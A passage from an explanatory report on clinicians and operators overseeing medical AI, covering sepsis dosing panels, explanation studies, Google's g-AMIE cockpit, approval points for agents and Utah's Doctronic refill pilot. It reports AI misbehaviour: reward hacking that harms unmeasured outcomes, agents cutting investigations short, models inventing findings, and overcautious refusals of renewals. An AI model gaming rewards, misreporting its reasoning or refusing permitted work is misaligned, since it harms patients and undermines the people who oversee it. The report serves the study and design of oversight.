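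Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses did not do significantly better than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The detailed results support only part of this conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in:

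- 80.0% of decisions with the list of five;
- 30.6% with a single diagnosis;
- 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning.

Step-by-step reasoning was far better than the list at getting radiologists to reject mistakes, but no better than a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often in the reasoning group (80% of cases) than in the single-diagnosis group (75%). Reasoning still had an advantage in one statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. Each form was also wrong on a different set of four to seven cases, so the percentages for wrong advice aren't directly comparable.

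The poor result for the list is relevant to a panel of candidate actions. Lists of treatments also led people towards poor options in the experiment with 228 physicians. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other possibilities. The septic woman's doctor might likewise treat A to D as the complete set and not consider other actions.

The evidence from imaging is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the software also highlighted parts of the image. The improvement from adding highlights was not significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the three versions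 in that order, so even a small gain could have come from looking at the scans again.

A clinician's experience may matter as much as the form of the advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that lists of diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output removed much of the benefit, and having the model reason step by step did not restore it. Less experienced physicians therefore had the most to lose from bad advice.

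### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians' ratings of how useful they find an explanation, which developers often ask for, are a poor guide to its effect. In the 2023 experiment with 86 doctors, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how closely they followed the explained advice. In the eye-tracking study, ratings were unrelated to how much the physicians looked at each explanation.

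Physicians rated the display of influential past patients the least useful of the four, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but looked at it more than any other relative to the space it occupied. It also contained the most text, so long looks may reflect slow reading or confusion, and eye-tracking can't replace measuring what people decide.

Jacobs and colleagues found a similar mismatch among clinicians with different levels of experience with machine learning. Those who described themselves as "extremely familiar" with it chose the recommended drug in 5% of cases, compared with 34% among those who were "not familiar at all". Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the advice as more useful, and they were also less accurate and more confident. Clinicians' average confidence was almost the same after correct advice (3.65 out of 5) as after wrong advice (3.62), so their confidence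 did not indicate whether the system had misled them.

The radiologists rated all three forms of advice as similarly helpful, despite the differences in accuracy. Lay participants in the studies of reward breakdowns also disliked some of the displays that helped them most. A hospital that chooses a panel from a satisfaction survey could easily pick the wrong one. It would learn more by planting a few errors in simulated cases and measuring how many of those errors, and how much sound advice, reviewers reject.

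### Deciding before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is for doctors to commit to a decision before they see the recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that people deferred more to AI advice when they saw it first. The effect also appeared in physicians and was especially strong when a language model's explanation came first.

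For the septic woman, the panel could stay hidden until her doctor had entered doses of fluid and noradrenaline. If the doctor entered no fluid and the system then recommended a litre, the difference would be hard to overlook. Choosing the doses first would also give the doctor a reason to think about the woman's heart before seeing D's high score.

The drawback of delaying advice is that good advice may come too late to help. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy significantly if physicians saw them before forming their first ideas, but hardly at all afterwards. One would expect this if people tend to stick with their own answer. The delay therefore helps doctors less when their first answer is wrong, though it protects them from bad advice when they start out right.

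Making a diagnosis or decision before seeing the AI's advice doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions from pictures, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their answers. Only 10% of the 50 doctors correctly disagreed with wrong advice, according to Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 paper. The physicians in the sepsis simulation followed the same order and did far better, but they were working in their own specialty and the errors were extreme, so their better results can't be attributed to the order alone. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first.

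### A traffic light for each recommendation

Another remedy resembles a warning on the panel. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors for three of the patients. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

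Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the score covers both sound and flawed advice, so physicians could not easily have raised it by rejecting everything. The study is also a rare direct test of a remedy with clinicians. But the physicians saw both cues together, so the light alone may have caused the entire improvement.

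The successful cue showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, whereas most explanations give the model's reasons and leave physicians to find the flaw. Using the cue requires less time and understanding, but it relies on the rating models to find errors. Those models may catch an error inserted by a researcher more readily than a natural one, which several models might share.

Half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed. In a hospital where only 2% were unsafe, most red lights would probably be false alarms, like the warnings in the earlier example. A light could also stay green for the septic woman if the other models used the same record, because it omits her heart failure.

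## Reviewing language-model agents before they act

The sepsis system chooses once every four hours from a fixed set of doses. Before it recommends anything, a language-model agent may take dozens of steps, such as questioning the patient, searching the record, ordering a test or sending a message. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic agent that typically makes 20 to 30 decisions per case, choosing among 21 physical examinations, 42 tests and eight specialist departments.

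A language-model agent usually has no action values to display, because the model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text, not how much a test or drug would help the patient.

Suppose an agent of this kind takes over the septic woman's case. It reads her chart, asks the nurse about her breathing and drafts an order for a litre of fluid. In place of action values, a panel could show her doctor any of the following:

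| Item on the panel | What the doctor can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative plans | Other treatments the agent wrote down | The agent may write them only because the panel requires a list, and their order doesn't measure their benefit |
| Evidence links | Where in the record a statement comes from | The linked entry may be out of date or may not support the statement, and the agent can leave out entries that contradict it |
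| Tool-call record, a log of every search, question and order | What the agent looked up and what came back | The log doesn't show how the agent used a result, and a check it never made leaves no entry |
| A separate checker's verdict | Whether a second model or a set of rules found a fault | The checker can be wrong, or can miss the same things as the agent |
| Stated confidence | How sure the agent claims to be | "80%" means little unless somebody has confirmed that the agent is right in about 80% of the cases where it gives that figure |

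The tool-call record is probably the most dependable of these, because ordinary software can record each call as the agent makes it, which prevents the agent from adding a search it never made.

### Written reasoning

Many agents also write out their reasoning. A doctor can check the facts and logic in that text, but it may not describe what produced the answer. Zhan and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 in which medical models gave correct answers without an essential image and made up findings to support their conclusions. If a model mentions a shadow on an X-ray it never received, its answer can't have come from the X-ray.

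Even accurate reasoning may do little to help the reader. In the experiment with 101 radiologists, participants were no better at rejecting wrong advice when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it gave only a single diagnosis. Reviewers can still use written reasoning as a list of claims to check against the record.

### The three agents in guardrailed AMIE

Google's g-AMIE (guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is the most fully described attempt at an interface for reviewing such an agent. Vedadi and colleagues divided the work among three agents.

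The dialogue agent talks to the patient by text, starting with a general medical history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the information collected so far. Once it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it asks questions to tell those diagnoses apart. It then reads its summary back to the patient, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

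The guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individual medical advice, meaning a patient-specific diagnosis or a tailored recommendation, such as a drug, test or referral. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn so that the conversation doesn't stall.

To test this checker, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations. Agreement among the three was only 80%, so the researchers used the labels of the two who agreed most. The checker matched those labels about 96% of the time. If the errors were independent, a 4% error rate would produce at least one wrong verdict in about 40% of conversations, which averaged about 13 turns each. The real error rate could be higher, because the researchers had also used these conversations to refine the checker's instructions.

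The note-writing agent starts when the conversation ends. It follows a standard medical format called a SOAP note:

- **Subjective:** what the patient reports.
- **Objective:** measurements and test results.
- **Assessment:** the possible diagnoses, with reasons.
- **Plan:** tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up.

The agent writes the Subjective and Objective parts from the transcript. It then uses the transcript and those two parts to write the Assessment and Plan, and then drafts a message to the patient. An early omission can therefore distort everything that follows. In one case, the agent overlooked the patient's upper right abdominal pain and then justified ranking an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

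The reasons in the note also come from a different agent than the one that ran the conversation. The note-writing agent makes the diagnosis from scratch, and its listed inputs don't include the dialogue agent's running list of possible diagnoses. A physician can read why gallbladder disease seems unlikely, but not why the dialogue agent stopped asking about it.

### The clinician cockpit

Ten outpatient physicians, with six to more than 30 years of experience, helped design the screen. In one-hour video calls, they described how they take over a patient from a colleague and then spent 20 minutes sketching an interface. All ten preferred the SOAP format and wanted easy access to the full conversation. They also wanted to be able to edit the note.

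The resulting cockpit shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and two possible messages to the patient on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript and the second message, which is a standard request for a follow-up consultation.

Physicians who used the cockpit found the choice between these two messages too narrow. In later interviews, they suggested adding options to call the patient, schedule a test or arrange emergency care.

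The published description of the cockpit does not mention a view of what the guardrail agent removed. The physician presumably reads the replies that the patient received, so a rewritten reply looks like any other. If the dialogue agent drafted "go to hospital now" for a man with chest pain, the guardrail agent should rewrite it, because the study's definition counts it as individual advice. The man would then wait for a physician who may not open his case for hours. If the cockpit listed removed text, as the septic woman's panel lists blocked candidates, an urgent removal could move him to the front of the queue. Most removals would be less important, and g-AMIE's notes are already long, so the cockpit should probably show only those about urgent care.

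### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and draft messages.

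Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had prepared them. Finally, 19 independent physicians rated the results, and software scored the diagnoses and plans against the answers written for each scenario.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the conversation | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
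| Leading diagnosis correct (software score) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Share of the correct next steps in the plan (software score) | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewed case rated favourably overall | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

This experiment varied who prepared the case. Reviewers used the same cockpit throughout, so the results don't show whether the cockpit, or any part of it, helped them decide.

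The comparison with clinicians also needs care. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind g-AMIE, produced the software scores, although the independent physicians also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) warns that the workflow probably makes clinicians look much worse than they are, because none of them had trained for it and physicians in particular aren't used to withholding advice while they take a history.

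### What the reviewers changed

Reviewers accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, but the independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the cases. In 43%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. They rated decisions appropriate even less often for cases that clinicians had prepared, at 40% in one group and 28% in the other.

Reviewers' edits did not reliably help. They improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four cases and made it worse in 13. Editing improved follow-up recommendations but generally made test recommendations worse. One explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were often already good, which left more room to make them worse than to improve them. Reviewers and raters may also have had different readers in mind, since some reviewers edited for billing or for other clinicians. Even so, a hospital shouldn't count every edit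 as a corrected mistake.

Many of the reviewers' edits added tests or urgent referrals that the draft lacked, or shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes, often by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis. Reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit the Plan in half of g-AMIE's cases. The plans needed review most, because they contained well under half of the correct next steps.

Vedadi and colleagues didn't plant errors in these drafts, so their study has no catch rate to compare with the sepsis simulation, in which physicians stopped 83% of unsafe doses. Some errors did occur naturally, and they put the rate of invented or misremembered details at 12.5% for g-AMIE, 14.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for early-career physicians. They also report that reviewers consistently corrected such details, but they base this on reading the cases and didn't measure how often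 it happened.

An omission like that of the abdominal pain is harder to catch than an extreme dose because the note reads smoothly without it. To notice it, the physician has to compare the note with the transcript. The cockpit allows this, but reading the whole transcript takes up some of the time that the draft saves.

Reviewing took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for complete text consultations in an earlier study, though this figure is rough because it compares two separate experiments. Reviews of g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. Seven reviewers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding.

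### From actors to patients

A later version of AMIE has talked to real patients under a different kind of oversight. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE told them which diagnoses were possible and advised them to discuss these with their clinician.

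A supervising physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to step in if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor stopped a conversation, but zero stops in 100 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of stops of up to about 3%. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

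Supervisors commented in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. A supervisor who watches the whole conversation can correct such problems within minutes, but watching takes up a physician's time until the conversation ends.

The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported having had no chance to look at either. They returned surveys for only 61% of the visits, so the share across all visits could be higher or lower. Evidently, some reviewers in a busy clinic will not open even a well-designed summary unless the workflow gives them time to read it.

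AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its first choice was right for 56%. Neither patients nor clinicians saw its management plans. Independent physicians rated them as similar in safety to the clinicians' plans but less practical and less cost-effective. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether the conversations improved care.

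A nationwide randomised study with the American provider Included Health may provide firmer evidence, but it was still under way according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. The video version of AMIE that Palepu (2026) presents has so far been tested only in simulated consultations.

### A good answer after too few questions

The agents that Murphy and Saenz trained on final results alone often committed to an action after too few questions. Their cases show what a physician could miss if she reads only the finished advice. In all three of their simulated tasks, the score for a case is

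R = U − 0.03n

where U is the value of the final action for that patient's true condition and n is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.81. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions and compare the agent with it.

In one task, an agent decided whether to renew a medicine. After learning from good examples, it asked 2.8 questions per case. Further training on the score alone reduced this to 1.3 and raised the average score from 0.32 to 0.43. About 0.045 of that gain came from losing fewer points for asking questions, and the rest came from better final actions. However, the average score for high-risk patients fell from 0.20 to 0.03. The size of this fall is uncertain because only seven of the 60 test cases involved high-risk patients and the researchers ran this training once.

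Another task concerned chest and abdominal pain. For one high-risk patient, the best strategy was to obtain four findings and then start emergency treatment, which scored 0.83. The agent trained on the score alone most often asked one question and then admitted the patient to hospital, which scored 0.17. A physician who saw only "admit to hospital" might find the plan sensible, even cautious.

Zhan and colleagues found a similar gap with published cases of rare disease. Their agent reached the correct diagnosis in 37.1% of 2,500 cases. When they also required it to have obtained at least half of the test results that supported the diagnosis, its success rate fell to 32.5%. So it made about one in eight of its correct diagnoses with less than half of that evidence. Half is an arbitrary threshold, and a physician can sometimes make a diagnosis from a single decisive test, but a correct answer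 doesn't guarantee a thorough investigation.

Murphy and Saenz argue that a supervisor should see which findings the agent requested, which of them changed its action, what it still didn't know when it committed, and whether other plausible findings would have changed the decision. For an invented man who takes tablets for high blood pressure, the panel could show:

The agent proposes renewing the tablets for three months. It asked about side effects, and none were reported. It has not checked kidney function, dehydration or other medicines. A marked fall in kidney function would change the plan.

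The second line can come from the tool-call record. The third line needs a checklist that clinicians have written for this kind of decision, because the record contains only what the agent did. For the last line, the software could run the agent again with one finding altered and see whether its recommendation changes.

This proposal is reasonable, but no clinician has tested it in these experiments. The simulated patients always answered correctly, and clinical experts had not validated the values given to each action. Reviewers who treated a long list of checks as a sign of quality would also favour agents that ask too many questions. In the pain task, one training method that separated asking from deciding led the agent to ask 5.0 questions on average, compared with about 3.9 for the best strategy, and to investigate mild cases too much.

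### Where to ask for approval

Developers also have to decide when an agent must stop and wait for a person. Vedadi and colleagues describe services that have made different choices:

| Approval point | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Mo, a chat agent from Alan Health: a doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over | Somebody can correct a conversation while it is going on | Very many approvals, most of them trivial |
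| Steps that are hard to undo | K Health: no prescription goes out without a physician's explicit review | The physician's attention goes to the actions that can do most harm | A missing check is not a step, so nobody has to approve it |
| The finished plan | g-AMIE: a physician approves the message after the conversation | The physician can judge the whole case at a time that suits her | She may find gaps only after the patient has left |

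A doctor responsible for 20 conversations a day, at 13 turns each, would have to approve 260 replies if every reply needed review, but only 20 plans if review waited until each plan was finished. An agent like the one Zhan and colleagues built could require 20 to 30 approvals per patient. Doctors who override most prescribing alerts would probably start to approve these requests out of habit too.

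Requiring approval only for steps that are hard to undo seems the obvious compromise, provided developers choose those steps carefully. Telling a patient that she may have cancer can't be undone, which is a good reason for g-AMIE to withhold every diagnosis until a physician has approved it. The version in the Boston study disclosed possible diagnoses immediately and relied on the live supervisor to deal with any problems.

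ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, passes a question to nurse-midwives only when it can't answer. This saves a lot of reviewing, but it depends on the software detecting when it can't answer reliably. An agent that stops after one question because its confidence is already high would never refer the case to a person.

The agent could read the septic woman's chart and ask the nurse about her breathing without permission, because these steps can do little harm. It should need approval to order a litre of fluid, because the fluid is hard to remove once it is in her veins. The approval request could include the whole plan and list the checks the agent had made and those it had skipped. Her doctor would then see in one place that nobody had examined her lungs or tested her response to a leg raise. None of these services or studies compared different points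 for requiring approval on the same cases, so the only support for this arrangement is reasoning about workload and harm. The arrangement also works only if the doctor is available when the request arrives.

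## What operators need to see across many patients

The septic woman's doctor can check a recommendation against her chart and a bedside examination, but some faults show up in neither. If a system recommends slightly too much noradrenaline for everyone, each dose can look reasonable. The operator's job is to compare hundreds of patients, which is the only way to notice the extra harm.

| Fault | Measure that would reveal it | Data it needs | Innocent explanation to rule out |
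|---|---|---|---|
| A reward channel rises but patients do no better | Each channel's trend, beside outcomes that the reward leaves out | Channel values, complications and later survival under each software version | Patients have become sicker, or staff now record more complications |
| A safety rule blocks treatment more often for one group | The block rate in each group among patients with the same confirmed condition | Every blocked action with its rule and the data behind it, plus patients' characteristics | The condition that the rule covers is more common in that group |
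| Reviewers accept everything | The share of known errors that reviewers reject | Simulated cases with planted errors, or independent second reviews | The system made few errors, so reviewers had little to reject |

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reward. Zhao points out that a policy can exploit what the reward leaves out and still be mathematically optimal. For example, a system rewarded for short hospital stays might learn to send patients home too early.

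Suppose developers retrain the invented sepsis system, and the new version recommends noradrenaline earlier and in larger doses. The treatment harm channel counts fluid in the lungs but leaves out disturbances of the heart's rhythm. These are the invented results for 1,000 patients treated under each version:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Survival to discharge | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure | 0.12 | 0.18 |
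| Treatment harm | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Total reward | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Serious rhythm disturbance (not in the reward) | 8% | 14% |
| Alive after 90 days (not in the reward) | 55% | 52% |

After the update, the reward rises by 0.06, all of it from blood pressure, but 60 more patients in every 1,000 have a rhythm disturbance and 30 more die within 90 days. A doctor who treats one patient with a rhythm disturbance sees good blood pressure and a complication that 8% of patients had before the update, so she has little reason to suspect the software.

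Counting deaths would be a slow way to compare the two versions. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change in 90-day survival runs from a fall of 7.4 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. The operator would need about 4,300 patients under each version for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall. The increase in rhythm disturbances is much clearer, with an interval of 3.3 to 8.7 points. Operators should therefore track the known side effects of the treatments a system recommends, especially any that the reward omits.

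If the hospital also started monitoring heart rhythm more closely that month, better detection could explain part of the increase. Comparing wards that have installed the update with similar wards that haven't would help separate the two causes.

### A rule that blocks one group more often

Suppose the fluid limit for heart failure blocks a litre for 288 of 1,000 patients over 75, but for only 78 of 1,000 younger patients. This could be perfectly proper, since heart failure is more common in old age. To find out, the hospital asks specialists to check who really has it:

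| | Over 75 | Blocked | 75 or younger | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure confirmed | 350 | 210 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| No heart failure | 650 | 78 (12%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |

Most of the gap between older and younger patients is justified, because the rule treats patients with confirmed heart failure the same at any age. But it also blocks fluid for 12% of older patients without the condition, six times the rate among younger patients without it. Older patients have longer records, which may contain more outdated diagnoses. The hospital should correct any outdated diagnoses rather than change the limit.

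A doctor treating one of the 78 patients would see only a blocked litre of fluid and an entry for heart failure, so the rule would appear to be working properly. The block rate also doesn't show how many of the 78 needed the fluid, so somebody would have to read their charts to find out.

### Acceptance rates and review times

Software can easily count how often reviewers accept recommendations and how long they take, but neither figure measures the quality of their review.

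A doctor's acceptance rate doesn't show whether they reject the right recommendations. Suppose two in every 100 recommendations are unsafe. A doctor who rejects exactly those two has an acceptance rate of 98%, and so does a doctor who accepts them and rejects two good ones. The rate also depends on how the software counts partial agreements. It is more useful for spotting changes to investigate. If a team's rate climbs from 85% to 99% while the system and the patients stay the same, the operator should find out why.

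Review time is informative mainly at the extremes. A reviewer who approves a 600-word draft in five seconds must have skipped most of it. But an experienced doctor can reject a tenfold overdose at a glance, and a ten-minute review may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted. Ordinary times reveal little, as in the experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. If a minimum time were compulsory, staff would probably just leave the screen open until it passed.

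A second doctor could check a random sample of accepted recommendations without knowing what the first doctor decided. This tests the whole process fairly but finds few errors. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe and reviewers perform as the physicians did in the sepsis simulation, about three of every 700 accepted recommendations will be unsafe, so a sample of 100 would more likely than not contain none. Operators can get a usable estimate of how often reviewers catch errors much sooner by planting errors in simulated cases, although reviewers may be more alert in an exercise than on a night shift.

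### What the log must contain

Zhao's "evidence ladder" has six rungs: formulating the problem, checking whether past records can address it, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study and monitoring after launch. The early rungs mostly concern the software alone. After launch, clinicians accept, change, delay or ignore its advice, so patients receive what Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy.

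Suppose the system recommends more noradrenaline for 100 patients. Sixty get it immediately, 25 get it two hours later and 15 get fluid instead. If survival improves, the advice may have been good, or the doctors may have rescued patients from bad advice. The hospital can't tell which without knowing what each doctor saw and did. If the log omits the advice, developers may also treat those 60 doses as independent medical judgements when they retrain the system, which will then learn from its own suggestions.

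Zhao recommends recording how the system presented its advice, how quickly clinicians responded, and any override or escalation. For the septic woman, a minimum entry could look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Patient and decision | Coded patient number; decision due at 14:00 |
| Versions | Model 3.2, rule set 12, screen layout 5 |
| Data used | 3,000 ml of fluid recorded; lactate result from 08:00; heart failure entry from 2019 |
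| Calculation | Scores, channel values and uncertainty for A to D; D blocked by the fluid limit |
| Display | 14:02: B at the top, A and C below, lactate warning visible; entry for D folded away and never opened |
| Response | 14:06: senior doctor changed B's dose from 0.25 to 0.20; reason given: "irregular pulse" |
| Treatment given | 14:25: pump running at 0.20 |
| Later events | Complications, and whether she is alive after 90 days |

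The calculation and the display need separate rows because the doctor may never have seen that the system blocked D. The order and the treatment also need separate rows because the new dose started 19 minutes after the doctor chose it, and a nurse might not have started it at all.

The same log tracks staff at work. If managers used it to rank doctors by speed or agreement, doctors could improve their figures without improving their decisions.

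### Dividing the work

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a repeating loop: monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene. People run this loop at different levels. Some watch single outputs in real time, others look for patterns across cases, and compliance staff or regulators enforce legal and contractual duties. One of the framework's examples is software that looks for bleeding in head scans:

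| Step | Radiologist, for one scan | Hospital, across many scans |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Notices a missed or false finding | Clinical safety officer follows trends on a dashboard |
| Assess risk | Judges whether the error endangers the patient | Safety officer considers whether a pattern is causing over- or undertreatment |
| Decide | Overrides the output | Governance committee limits the software to certain patient groups |
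| Intervene | Corrects the report | Clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor |

Information has to pass between the levels. A doctor who deletes an outdated heart failure entry solves the problem for one patient, but nobody will look for the other 77 unless the safety officer hears about it. Gaube and colleagues suggest weekly or monthly reviews, plus extra ones after incidents and software updates. They also warn that combined figures can hide errors that matter clinically, so the safety officer should read some individual cases.

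The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for four uses of AI, including automated insulin delivery. In a hiring example, this showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other, so the template can reveal gaps in the design of oversight. The researchers didn't test whether using it reduces harm, which is their own standard for effective oversight.

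### Staged review in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah officials waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The agent asks patients about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in their health. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. It must refer complicated cases to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs. Some need careful monitoring, such as the blood thinner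 apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- **First 250 patients:** a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Next 1,000 patients:** physicians review every decision afterwards.
- **From then on:** physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article says the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, which conflicts with the agreement.

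It also gives results for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information about a case, a second physician reviewed it. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The agent declined to renew the other 28% of requests, and physicians thought it had been overly cautious in 31% of these.

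Of every 100 requests, the agent recommended about 72 renewals. The first physician had doubts about six or seven, and two of those remained unapproved after the second opinion. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and most disagreements involved mild risks.

These figures are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. A renewal also counted as appropriate if either physician approved it, which makes a high figure easier to reach. If each physician approved 30% of unsafe renewals, independently of the other, 51% of unsafe renewals would count as appropriate.

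The physicians also judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, two physicians and the AI could agree and all be wrong. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, raised the problem of missing history at a board meeting, according to minutes the State of Utah published. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, and the state's slides list better record requirements among its improvements.

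The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Even if none of the first 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%.

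Rare errors will be harder to find in the last phase. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten are dangerous. A random 5% sample would contain, on average, one dangerous renewal every two months. Doctronic also plans automated checks of every conversation, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician. Sampling renewals of high-risk drugs more heavily would also help.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said that every refill requires clinical judgement and that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The American College of Physicians (2026) expressed concern and called for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

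### The power to pause

The state refused the board's request. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every refill. It also said that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. The published protocol lists what to measure, such as agreement between the AI and physicians, but doesn't state what figure would count as a failure. A hospital should set these limits before launch, because otherwise a committee that likes the system can keep asking for more data.

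Operators can usually intervene without stopping the whole system. Utah removed one drug from the list and let the rest continue. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes intervention from an emergency shutdown. A person can reject one decision, or temporarily take over or change a threshold, and the system then resumes. For the sepsis system, an operator could exclude patients with heart failure, return to the previous version, or hide the recommendations while the software keeps logging them.

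In Herrmann's account, interventions end after a set time or event, so nobody can forget to switch the system back. That suits a self-parking car that has stopped for a group of children, but it would be dangerous for a dosing system that the hospital has suspended over possible harm. Somebody should have to approve that restart. Herrmann's idea of trying a new threshold on old cases before adopting it suits hospitals better. A safety officer could use it to see how many past patients a stricter fluid limit would have affected.

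Whoever has the power to pause the software must be able to do so at night, and staff must still be able to treat patients without it.

### Is clinician review doing the work of testing and regulation?

A hospital can buy a poorly tested system and call it safe because a doctor reviews its recommendations. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic, with individual overseers taking the blame for failures that designers or organisations caused. Productivity targets may reward quick acceptance, and relying on AI can erode the skills that reviewers need. Utah relied on physician review to defend its pilot, citing review of every refill as its reason not to suspend the programme. That reason no longer applies once the agent starts sending renewals to pharmacies without prior review.

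One reply is that testing before launch can't cover everything. Problems like the septic woman's outdated record, or a new medicine that a patient forgets to mention, may be discovered only when somebody asks. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat human oversight as one layer of protection within a larger risk management system.

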